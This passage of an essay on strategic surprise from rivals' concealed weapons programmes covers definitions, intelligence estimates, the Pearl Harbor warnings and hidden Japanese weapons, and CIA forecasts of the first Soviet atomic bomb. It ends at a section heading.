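# Strategic Surprise from Rivals' Concealed Weapons and Technology Programs

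## What strategic surprise is and what a rival can hide

Strategic surprise is an unexpected act or development by a rival that overturns a state's core planning assumptions and forces a major response. The best-known examples are attacks, above all Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A technology can have the same effect without an attack. The first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the satellite Sputnik in 1957 both made the United States rethink its plans. Scholars took up the subject during the Cold War, when governments feared a nuclear strike without warning, so much of the literature concerns the opening hours of wars. Hidden programmes develop more slowly. A state may spend ten years building something that its rival doesn't know about, or thinks is smaller, cruder or further from completion than it is. The rival may also believe that a programme exists when the state is building nothing.

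In a standard definition by the political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, strategic surprise occurs when the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike." A state can anticipate most of these and still be surprised. War on the Rocks' *This Isn’t the Surprise You Were Expecting* gives two examples from 1941. Washington expected war with Japan but not an attack on Pearl Harbor, and Moscow expected Germany to attack eventually but not when it did.

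Betts's definition ends with a strike, though, and a bomb test in Kazakhstan is not a strike on anyone. Arnold's remedy is to judge "strategic" by the consequences for the victim instead of by what the other side was trying to do. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, go the same way and offer four criteria:

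- **Who causes it.** A rival that gains a power-altering capability can cause strategic surprise even if the surprised state had that capability first.
- **Who is surprised.** It has to be a decision maker responsible for the relevant policy. Prior warning does not rule surprise out, since people ignore warnings.
- **How much it disrupts.** The effect must run deep and wide in at least one domain.
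- **What follows.** The event must warrant a major response or change of policy.

The last criterion is odd because it makes an event's status as a strategic surprise depend partly on how the surprised government chooses to respond. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that the label is therefore "somewhat discretionary". Arnold concedes much the same about his own test, which analysts can apply only in retrospect.

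Surprise also comes in degrees. Arnold points out that the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 would have been a bigger shock had they become operational before American intelligence found them. The historian Azar Gat makes a similar point in *Strategic Surprise*, an exchange published in 2025 by INSS, an Israeli research institute. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence judged that Syria was not heading for war, yet its reports of the Syrian build-up led the army to reinforce the Golan Heights from 77 tanks to 177. Gat thinks the extra tanks were among the things that kept the Golan from falling.

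### Intentions and capabilities

Capability surprise is strategic surprise about what a rival can do, rather than what it intends to do. The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the Pentagon, used the term for surprises from three sources: a new technology, an existing technology fielded faster than expected, and old equipment used in a new way.

Many famous surprises came from misjudging a rival's intentions rather than from a hidden capability. Washington knew about China's capability before China entered the Korean War in 1950, and the Defense Science Board attributes the surprise to a belief that China "wouldn't dare". Langan Riekhof and Lin note that in Cuba, too, the missile itself was already known, and the shock was Moscow's readiness to put it there. The Soviet bomb was the opposite case, because Washington already knew that Stalin wanted one and the surprise was about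 capability.

A rival's capabilities should be easier to establish than its intentions, because a factory or stockpile already exists and a spy or a photograph can in principle reveal it, while an intention may not exist yet. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, gave the example of an airfield in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. An analyst who estimates whether a country will lengthen its runways may be estimating something nobody can know, because the country may not have decided. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) reports a related distinction from Betts, that warning about technical facts depends mostly on collecting information, while warning about political choices depends mostly on analysing it.

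Better spying can uncover hidden programmes to some extent. But half the questions about a programme are forecasts, such as when it will succeed, which even its own engineers don't know.

Judgements of capability and intention also distort each other. Arnold recounts that in 1973 Israeli and American analysts correctly judged that Egypt and Syria could not retake their lost territory by force, and so concluded that the two would not attack. But President Sadat of Egypt attacked to shake the belief that Israel was invincible. Intelligence professionals use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that a rival has the same values as oneself, and reasons and builds the same way.

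### Five things to get wrong

An outsider can misjudge a secret programme in at least five respects.

The most basic thing a rival can hide about a program is its **existence**. During the Second World War, Germany trusted its Enigma cipher machine while Britain was reading Enigma messages with the help of a machine called the Bombe. According to the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, Britain did not declassify the Bombe until the mid-1970s.

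The **date of success** matters because defence plans follow a schedule. The National Academies use a separate category, temporal surprise, for cases where a rival succeeds sooner than anyone planned for.

**Scale** is the size of a weapons or technology program, and it is often evidence for the program's other hidden features. Robert Furman, who went to Japan after the war to look for an atomic bomb project, reasoned that a Japanese warehouse with 40,000 feet of floor space could not be a serious competitor because the American plant at Oak Ridge covered about a million. This was mirror-imaging too, though it happened to give the right answer.

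**Quality** is how well a weapon or technology works. The United States knew that the Soviet navy had submarines. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States missed the foreign technology that made the later ones quiet, but this did less harm because it had prepared for quieter submarines in general.

Last comes **intended use**. American sailors knew about Japanese aircraft long before the first kamikaze pilot flew one into a ship.

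The cases that matter most for hidden programmes fall out roughly like this:

| Case | Chiefly misjudged | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Intended use | War expected, but not there |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Date of success | About four years before the likeliest date |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Quality | A "backward" rival got there first |
| Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation | Scale | A banned programme behind a civilian front |
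| Iraq, 2003 | Existence | Feared weapons programmes that were not there |

The sorting is rough, and Sputnik could as easily go under date. Iraq was the only false alarm, a belief in a programme that did not exist, while the other cases were failures to see something real.

Writers on surprise tend to collect cases in which a threat was missed. The Defense Science Board listed 18 historical surprises with their causes, many of which fit the five headings. "Wouldn't dare" is a mistake about intended use, "not up to it" about quality, and "years away" about date. The list includes no false alarms, although the panel compiled it five years after the search for Iraq's weapons had come up empty. Anyone who learned about surprise from that list would conclude that it is always safer to assume a rival poses a greater threat.

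### Fundamental surprise and the case of Hiroshima

Surprises that nobody on the losing side had imagined look worse than those that come from getting a date or a number wrong. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, calls these fundamental surprises, and contrasts them with situational surprises, where the victim knew of the threat but thought it improbable in the circumstances. The distinction matters to Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, because it affects how quickly a service can recover. A service that has been watching an enemy can recover quickly because it already has the linguists and files, while one that never looked has to build them up in the middle of a war.

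Writers disagree on how to distinguish fundamental from situational surprise. Shapira credits the distinction to Zvi Lanir, who in 1983 used "fundamental" for a victim's discovery that its picture of itself was false. Lanir therefore classed the Yom Kippur War as a fundamental surprise for Israel. Bar classes it as situational because the two attacking armies were the ones Israeli intelligence watched most closely.

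The atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 looks like Bar's strongest example, and he considers it a fundamental surprise for Japan's leadership. But he also writes that Japan knew of the technology and deemed it infeasible. This is in tension with calling the bombing a fundamental surprise, because the Japanese must have considered the technology to judge it infeasible.

Japan had considered it at some length. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) describes an army project under the physicist Yoshio Nishina that officially began in April 1941. His team initially concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not in practice. A navy committee then met several times between July 1942 and March 1943, and concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during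 the war. The committee estimated that Japan would need ten years to build one, and then disbanded.

The belief persisted even after the explosion. On 7 August, according to the Atomic Archive's *What Happened*, technical officials in Tokyo insisted that the bomb was not atomic. They said that American technique was not that advanced, and that even if it were, the Americans would not carry such an unstable weapon across the Pacific. The military investigators who went to Hiroshima also doubted at first that the bomb was atomic, but changed their minds when they saw the damage.

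Hiroshima was therefore a situational surprise by Bar's own definition. Japan got the date wrong because it had a low opinion of American engineering. The label Bar gave it may still fit part of the government. Nishina's military liaison, a major general, once asked him why the army should not just use ten kilograms of ordinary explosive if a bomb needed ten kilograms of uranium. Generals who thought like that may never have grasped that an atomic bomb was possible, whatever the physicists had told them.

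If even Hiroshima fails the strict test, few events will pass it. The Defense Science Board found that in nearly every case where the United States was surprised, someone had foreseen the situation. With hundreds of forecasts in circulation, one will usually turn out to be right, and the panel says the correct ones did not stand out at the time, so the finding is less damning than it sounds. Surprise despite warning is more common, and it is the theme of Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982). Stalin, for example, had abundant warning of the German invasion but held back from defensive measures because he thought they might provoke it.

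### Estimates, denial and deception

An estimate is an intelligence service's judgement of a rival's capability or intention, with its stated uncertainty. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how the agencies produce one. Officials circulate terms of reference, which fix the questions and divide up the work. One or more analysts write a draft from whatever the agencies have, including agents' reports, intercepted signals, overhead pictures and foreign media. Senior officials from all the agencies then negotiate the text, often at length, and the agency heads consider the result. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or in a footnote. John McLaughlin, who once ran the process, complained that negotiation watered down the judgements. The estimates also describe only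 the foreign side and do not compare it with American forces and plans, a limit that matters a good deal for any state that thinks it is ahead.

The stated uncertainty has two parts, likelihood and confidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the office that coordinates American intelligence, ties each likelihood term to a range, so that "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. A president who reads that a rival is "unlikely" to have a weapon by next year may therefore face nearly even odds. British analysts use the same word for roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines confidence as how sound the basis for the likelihood judgement is, and British analysts rate it high, moderate or low. For a hidden programme, the confidence rating probably deserves more attention than the percentage, because "unlikely"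 with low confidence can mean that nobody has seen inside the suspected site.

Rivals deliberately target those foundations. *Strategic Denial and Deception*, an article in an intelligence-studies journal, defines denial as blocking information that would reveal the truth to an opponent, and deception as causing the opponent to believe something untrue. Britain's silence about the Bombe was denial. Russia used deception before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 by making its preparations look like training exercises. The two usually go together, since a state that cannot hide a building can still offer an innocent explanation for it. Both also make later analysis harder. Once a rival has a reputation for hiding things, a search that finds nothing could mean that the site is empty or that its contents are well hidden. An analyst who leans too far toward either explanation will miss a real program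 or raise a false alarm.

### AI terms and a hard case

Applying these questions to artificial intelligence requires three terms. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute among the main drivers of recent progress, along with better algorithms and data. Compute is mostly a question of scale, whereas a model's abilities are a question of quality. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware.

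Langan Riekhof and Lin report that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 AI model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. The case complicates the definition of strategic surprise, because it is unclear whether a development qualifies if specialists expected it.

Under the Hoover criteria, a publicly known development can still be a strategic surprise, because the surprised party has to be a decision maker, and researchers do not make national policy. Arnold's test gives the same result, since it covers events that governments had warning of but did not build into their strategy. The obvious objection is that officials could then turn public knowledge into a strategic surprise simply by not reading it. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the founding of a new defence research agency within months of Sputnik, but they name no comparable response to DeepSeek,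 so they have not shown that DeepSeek, their leading example, meets their fourth criterion.

The broad definition is still the better one, provided a major response follows. States plan according to what their leaders believe, and a plan based on a false belief fails in the same way whether or not a specialist could have corrected it. But the remedy depends on whether specialists knew. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the policymakers' surprise to too little contact between officials and researchers, which costs little to fix and requires no spying. When a rival has concealed its programme well, a government's own scientists may not know about it either.

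## Why warnings are missed: Pearl Harbor

American officials had a lot of evidence about Japan in the autumn of 1941, but the attack on Pearl Harbor still caught them unprepared. On 7 December about 350 aircraft from six Japanese carriers struck the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. They killed some 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. American codebreakers were reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher, and Washington had sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, an explicit "war warning" ten days earlier.

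### Signals and noise

Most later writers start from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She used "signals" for the evidence that pointed to the true danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. After the attack, anyone could pick out the signals because they knew what to look for. Before the attack, each signal also fitted some other Japanese plan, and much of the evidence pointed to an advance south, towards the British and Dutch colonies, or north into Siberia.

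The best evidence was MAGIC, the American name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Only a dozen or so people in Washington saw it, including the president and the heads of the army and navy. Kimmel was not among them. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, thought Kimmel had access because someone had misinformed Stark, according to Defense Media Network. Even those who saw the messages could not easily compare October's with December's, because couriers brought them in locked pouches and took them away after they were read.

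| Evidence | Who saw it | Other ways to read it |
|---|---|---|
| September: Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate which ships lie in which part of Pearl Harbor | MAGIC readers in Washington, not Kimmel | Routine ship-watching, which Japanese consulates did in other ports too |
| November: Tokyo tells its envoys that after the 29th things will happen "automatically" | MAGIC readers in Washington, not Kimmel | An attack on Malaya, Thailand or the Dutch East Indies |
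| 1 December: Japanese warships change their radio call signs, a month after the last change | Navy radio analysts and Kimmel | Preparation for a southern campaign |
| Early December: Tokyo orders embassies and consulates to destroy codes | Washington and Kimmel | War somewhere, or a precaution in case of it |
| Late November on: the carriers drop out of radio traffic | Kimmel's intelligence staff | Carriers waiting in home waters |

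Washington's war warning listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. Other evidence drew attention to the wrong part of the ocean. According to the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018), Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, noted in his diary in late November that Japan was building up forces in the Mandated Islands, a Japanese-run group south-west of Hawaii. He was sending two bombers to photograph them. Kimmel also had reason to look that way. His dawn patrol of ten planes flew south on the morning of the attack, according to a report in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, while the Japanese carriers were to the north.

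Some warnings did mention Pearl Harbor itself. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour, heard through the Peruvian legation, that Japan was planning a surprise attack on the base. Naval intelligence forwarded the report to Kimmel with a note saying it did not believe the rumour. Shortly after seven on 7 December an American destroyer radioed that it had depth-charged a submarine at the harbour entrance. Crews had reported false submarine contacts before, and officers were still trying to confirm this one when the first bombs fell most of an hour later.

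A weak point in Wohlstetter's account is that the diplomatic messages Washington was reading never mentioned an attack on Hawaii, because Tokyo had not told its diplomats about it. The Japanese navy sent the plans in its own code, which the Americans could not yet read to any useful extent. Parker, in *United States Cryptologic History*, examined naval messages that nobody translated until 1945 and found that they clearly pointed to the creation of a massive carrier strike force. *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, a US government history, attributes the failure to read naval traffic in time to a shortage of codebreakers and says outright that Japanese deception was not the cause. The US Navy had assigned people to diplomatic traffic whom it could have used on naval traffic.

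Robert Hanyok (2008), a historian of signals intelligence, thinks Japanese radio silence and false traffic misled American radio analysts so well that Kimmel and his staff expected no attack. This can be reconciled with the explanation that the Americans missed the attack because they could not read Japan's orders. Analysts who cannot read messages can still study which stations are sending and how much. False traffic is meant to defeat that method, and it would have done little against a service that was reading the orders.

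Part of the trouble in 1941 was that the decisive signals never reached an analyst. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025) notes that four Japanese carriers were unaccounted for. When Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, admitted this on 2 December, Kimmel asked whether the carriers could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland next to Honolulu, without Layton knowing it. Layton said he hoped somebody would have sighted them before then.

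### What Americans did not know Japan could do

Popular accounts usually cover only the warnings about time and place. But the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought that surprise at Pearl Harbor might also have involved "some measure of genuine novelty introduced by the enemy" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). This capability part of the surprise involved at least three things that Japan used that morning and a fourth that American crews encountered at sea a few months later.

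**Shallow-water torpedoes** did much of the damage to the battleships at Pearl Harbor, which was about 45 feet deep. According to HistoryNet, a torpedo dropped from a plane typically plunged at least 90 feet before rising to its running depth, so one dropped there would be expected to hit the bottom.

The navy's planners relied on a similar assumption. The Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941) is a letter of 15 February 1941 in which Stark told Kimmel to assume that planes needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and that 150 feet was desirable. He was thinking about torpedo attacks because British planes had torpedoed Italian battleships at Taranto three months earlier, but he put the depth there at 84 to 90 feet. Kimmel replied in March, in a letter that is now the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Exhibit No. 18 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), that he wanted no torpedo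 nets until somebody developed a light one that crews could lay quickly. The congressional report *Pearl Harbor Attack* records that Admiral Claude Bloch, who ran the local naval district, also advised against nets, partly because the harbor was only 45 feet deep.

The guidance changed on 13 June, when Admiral Royal Ingersoll, Stark's deputy, wrote to the naval districts that American and British torpedoes had recently made excellent runs after dives of considerably less than 75 feet (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). He said that no minimum depth could guarantee a ship's safety any more, but that an attack in ten fathoms (60 feet) or more was "much more likely". Kimmel got a copy. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum says that the letter's meaning for a harbour as shallow as Pearl Harbor was unclear, which seems fair. A commander who still wanted to rely on shallow water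 for protection could find support in the letter's third paragraph.

Stark's February letter contained a hint of better evidence. He mentioned that the French were keeping the battleship *Richelieu* inside double nets at Dakar, in West Africa, although the water there was very shallow. He did not mention that British planes had attacked the ship there with torpedoes in July 1940, in water charted at seven fathoms, or 42 feet, which is shallower than Pearl Harbor. Admiral James Richardson, Kimmel's predecessor, had dismissed the torpedo threat in November 1940 and later acknowledged that an investigation might have turned up the Dakar attack.

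Japan's specific solution was very recent and a well-kept secret. After long testing, Japanese engineers added wooden tail fins and sheaths that broke away when the torpedo hit the water, and aircrews were still practising with them at Kagoshima in October 1941. The Americans learned about the fins by examining torpedo remains after the attack. However, American officers had heard about the general danger beforehand and discounted it.

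**Massed carriers** come closest to something nobody looked for. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis based on the American intelligence files, calls carriers the most underreported subject of the years between the wars. Most reports were less than a page long and described the ships themselves, and the Americans still did not know how Japan would use them in battle. This was partly due to concealment. When American destroyers came close to Japanese carriers in 1927 and 1934, the escorts laid smoke to hide the flying.

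For most of that time, though, Japan had no settled carrier doctrine to discover. Its own officers disagreed about whether carriers should support the battleships or attack independently. The navy did not combine its carrier divisions into a single First Air Fleet until April 1941, and the line-up that went to Hawaii dates from September. Even a spy's perfect account of Japanese carrier doctrine from 1939 would have been out of date by the attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) describes American radio analysts as still interpreting Japanese naval activity in 1941 in terms of an older defensive strategy, in which the carriers and most of the battleships stayed in home waters.

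Americans received details of the Zero fighter before the attack on Pearl Harbor but did not believe them. In January 1941 the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit of one at an exhibition in Tokyo. He reported its weight, engine power and wing alloy. According to Pyke, some of his readers accused him of understating the weight and overstating the speed, and American engineers could not see why anyone would build so light a fighter. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the Zero's designer saved weight by leaving out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. The Zero outperformed the American navy's Wildcat in nearly every respect.

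The B5N, the plane that carried the torpedoes to Pearl Harbor, was even less of a secret. An American officer photographed three in 1939 and later spent an hour inspecting one from 50 feet away. In 1940 the Chinese captured one intact and tested it, and the American attaché sent home accurate figures. Nobody who wrote or read these reports remarked that the plane was an entirely Japanese design, or drew any conclusion about what else Japanese designers could do.

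Cruisers and destroyers carried the **Type 93 torpedo**, later known as the Long Lance, so it played no part at Pearl Harbor. It burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air, which gave it a long range and almost no visible wake. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, gives its range as 12 nautical miles at 50 knots or 22 at 35 knots, with a 1,080-pound warhead. American crews typically fired their own torpedoes from within five miles.

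Japan went to some trouble to hide its 24-inch Type 93 torpedo. In March 1937, when the weapon had been in service for two years, American attachés visited the main torpedo school and asked whether Japan was considering anything larger than the usual 21 inches. Their hosts replied that such a weapon would be too cumbersome for destroyers, then hurried them over to look at a 21-inch torpedo. In 1940 a Japanese informant approached the American naval attaché in Tokyo and described the Type 93. Naval intelligence vouched for the source as "impeccable" and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, which rejected it. The bureau's experts thought that Japan could not have developed a better torpedo than their own, and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. The American and British navies had both tried it and essentially given up.

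The bureau had little evidence to support its confidence in its own torpedoes. They were expensive and scarce, so it never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, and submarine crews discovered the faults in combat. Cox counts seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships that the Type 93 sank, with over 3,100 American sailors dead. In most cases the victims thought they were out of range. According to Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, the US Navy lost all but one of the major engagements off Guadalcanal in 1942 and 1943, although it had radar. The torpedo was only part of the reason, since the Japanese had also trained much harder for night fighting. American naval intelligence did not acknowledge that Japan was using 24-inch torpedoes until April 1943.

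### Why good reports did not register

Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002) examines how the American services followed foreign military innovation between the wars. Forest's *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (2003) summarises three patterns that Mahnken drew from nine cases. Intelligence agencies are more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones. They notice small changes to weapons proven in war more readily than technology or doctrine untested in combat. They also find innovation more easily in areas their own services are exploring than in areas those services have ignored or rejected.

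This fits the Type 93 very well, since the US Navy had turned away from oxygen torpedoes and had taken torpedoes off its cruisers. It fits the massed carriers fairly well, because no navy had yet used carriers that way in a war. It doesn't fit the Zero, because fighters were an established weapon, the Americans were building their own, and the Zero had been in combat over China since 1940.

Pyke attributes the surprise of the Zero to a fixed belief that Japan could only copy foreign aircraft. American observers identified the G3M, a bomber of wholly Japanese design, first as a copy of a Junkers and later as a copy of a Heinkel. One "reliable" report described the Zero as having two engines, one at each end, and the naval attaché traced this imaginary aircraft to a Fokker. The belief had been true in the 1920s, when Japan bought and copied foreign aircraft, but nobody updated it when Japan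 stopped.

Older histories, above all John Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986), blame racism for the missed warnings. Pyke gives more weight to secrecy. In the 1920s the Japanese navy answered the attachés' letters in full and let them wander around aircraft factories, and American estimates of Japanese air power were accurate. After the war with China began in 1937, Japan shut the attachés out, and the estimates got much worse. Officers with little new information fell back on old opinions and expressed them more harshly. I expect each explanation to fit some reports, but secrecy cannot explain one case from this period, in which an American officer inspected a Japanese torpedo plane for an hour.

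Mirror-imaging led American officers to underestimate Japan's torpedo strength. American destroyers carried no spare torpedoes, so the officers compared the two fleets by counting torpedo tubes. But most Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried spares, and their crews could reload in three to five minutes. Pyke estimates that Japan's light ships could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in a battle as the Americans assumed.

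A little more mirror-imaging would have helped Americans assess Japanese air power. Japanese fighter pilots had developed tactics much like the American ones, but American observers mistook their looser formations for poor flying. In a comparison of the two navies published in 1941, William Puleston, a former director of naval intelligence, expected them to be much alike in ships and tactics, except in carriers, where he thought Japan would lag behind.

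American intelligence also overestimated Japan, crediting it with large cruisers that did not exist. Informants described ships of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and the US Navy ordered six large cruisers to counter them. When Japan's naval staff learned of the order, it planned large cruisers of its own but never began building them. The American mistake fits Mahnken's first pattern, since American officers already took big ships with big guns seriously.

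### Whether surprise can be prevented

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable. His argument starts with the ambiguity of the evidence. Analysts fill gaps in sparse evidence with what they already believe, and a large body of evidence will contain some support for almost any belief. Collecting more brings in noise along with signals. Analysts also cannot simply drop their preconceptions, because they need some theory of the rival to interpret a message about ships in a harbour.

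The next premise is that acting on a warning has drawbacks. An alert wears out crews and machines, and a false alert makes the next one less believable. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. The fleet's command had considered an air attack on Pearl Harbor too improbable to justify keeping fighter squadrons constantly ready, which would have cut deeply into training. Kimmel also had too few patrol planes to search in every direction every day, and he was saving them for the opening of the war.

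Betts's last premise is that the remedies create new errors. Analysts who always assume the worst will raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. Official devil's advocacy becomes a ritual. Sharing secret evidence more widely puts its source at risk, which was why Washington let so few people read MAGIC. A service that has just missed one danger may also overcorrect and see another that does not exist.

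Betts concludes that reform can reduce failures only modestly, and that states should prepare to survive them. The Defense Science Board similarly assumed that surprise can be managed but not eliminated. If these premises hold, a state will suffer some failures over a long enough period. They do not show that the Americans were bound to miss the attack on Pearl Harbor, although readers could take the word "inevitable" to mean that.

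Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), objected that scholars had studied only intelligence failures. Ambiguity and bureaucratic muddle might be just as common when intelligence succeeds, and if so, they would not explain why it fails. He therefore compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when Japan sent four of the carriers used at Pearl Harbor against an American atoll north-west of Hawaii and again counted on surprise.

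By then the Americans could read parts of the Japanese naval code. They knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. To find out where that was, they had Midway broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, set an ambush with three carriers, and his forces sank all four Japanese carriers. There was noise in 1942 as well, and some officers in Washington expected a different target. Levite inferred that in 1941 the Americans had no good warning to misread. The naval messages that nobody translated until 1945 are strong evidence for this.

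Betts replied in a 1989 review that Midway happened in the middle of a war. Nobody had to judge whether Japan would fight, or worry that moving the fleet would provoke it. Wirtz points out in *Theory of Surprise* that a carrier strike near Hawaii was also no longer a novel idea after Pearl Harbor. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better codebreaking.

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) looks at more cases, including terrorist plots that the authorities foiled. It finds that prevention depends on warning specific enough to act on and leaders who are receptive to it. General warnings, such as that Japan might one day attack Hawaii, are common and seldom lead to action. Both conditions were met at Midway, where Nimitz trusted his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, who had also served Kimmel.

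Betts could accept nearly all of this. The remaining disagreement is about how much a government can do to create the two conditions in advance. Levite and Dahl think it can do a good deal by collecting the right material and building trust between commanders and intelligence officers. A follower of Betts would answer that a careful attacker denies its target specific warning, and that leaders tend to become receptive after a disaster, as Nimitz's navy had. The foiled plots Dahl cites only partly answer this objection, because arresting a suspect takes far fewer resources than putting a fleet on alert.

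The 1940 report on the Type 93 torpedo was specific, came from a good source, and reached the right office, so better collection would not have helped. Dahl's second condition failed, and the case supports Betts's point about preconceptions. His point about the burden of acting on warnings is weaker for these weapons than for attacks. In several battles around Guadalcanal, American ships held a steady course while firing their guns because their commanders thought Japanese torpedoes could not reach them. Telling captains in 1940 that the torpedoes might reach them would have taken very little effort, even if the bureau thought the report was probably wrong.

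### The attacker's estimate

Japan's plan worked partly because it looked reckless to the United States. Wirtz builds on the strategist Michael Handel's idea that a very risky operation becomes less risky because the victim thinks it so unlikely. A weaker state is drawn to surprise because for a few hours it faces an enemy that isn't fighting back. But a government that needs surprise that badly also tends to ignore evidence about how its victim will respond.

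Pearl Harbor was a great success as a raid, and Japan lost only 29 aircraft, but the gains were smaller than they looked. No American carriers were in port, and the US Navy eventually returned six of the eight battleships to service. Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who led the force, left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base intact.

Japan's larger error was misjudging how Americans would respond. Its leaders knew about American industry, and Cox notes that senior naval officers respected it, but they hoped they would not have to face all of it. A plan they adopted on 15 November 1941 relied on Germany to help defeat Britain and on the United States losing the will to continue. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the raid, wanted it to break American morale at the outset. Congress declared war the day after the raid, with one dissenting vote.

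Tokyo had judged American capability fairly well but American intentions badly. American intelligence had long held that Japan could not win a drawn-out industrial war, and Pyke's files show that this was its most accurate judgement. But the judgement may have done some harm in 1941. The historian Douglas Ford argues that being right about Japan's economic weakness made American officers more dismissive of what its navy could do in the short term.

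## Getting the date wrong: the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik

After the Second World War, the American government tried to fix what had gone wrong at Pearl Harbor by giving one office the job of combining every agency's evidence. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) held that job until late 1950, when the CIA broke up the office. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the main specific complaint against ORE was that it had failed to predict the first Soviet atomic test. ORE knew the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, and even knew a post office box some of the scientists used, but it expected the first bomb almost four years later than it came.

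American intelligence was about right on when the Soviet Union would launch a satellite, and the people shocked by Sputnik in October 1957 were mostly outside the government. Many Americans nevertheless thought that intelligence had misjudged the date again, as it had with the Soviet atomic bomb.

### What the CIA forecast

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. On 6 July 1948, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, had sent President Truman a memorandum titled *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The estimate gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. If "mid" means 1 July, the test came ten months before the earliest date and three years and ten months before the most probable one.

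Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the bomb arrived at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but this memorandum, which they cite, contradicts that claim. The closest thing to support for the five-year figure is a briefing chart from the week after the test, which gave 1951 as the earliest date, 1953 as the most likely, and 1955 as another possibility.

Hillenkoetter erred in the other direction. In October 1949 he told a congressional committee that the CIA had made an "error of a few months", as quoted by Burr (2009), who collected the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. He could say this only by measuring from the date his memorandum had called remotely possible. The committee's chairman replied by reading out the mid-1953 date.

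The forecasts had not improved with practice:

| Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | How late, against the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to over 4 years |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest | At least 4 months |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | At least 16 months, probably over 3 years |
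| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months, or 3 years 10 months |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |

ORE issued the last of these estimates three weeks after the test. Other American guesses were further off. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford report in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996) that in April 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and Robert Oppenheimer, its leading physicist, both thought the Soviets were ten years away from a bomb. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January 1951.

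At least one official objected to the December 1947 estimate at the time. Northrup and Rock, who later described the detection of the test for the CIA's internal journal, write that an agency's director of intelligence thought such an optimistic finding would give its readers a false sense of security.

### How the analysts got to 1953

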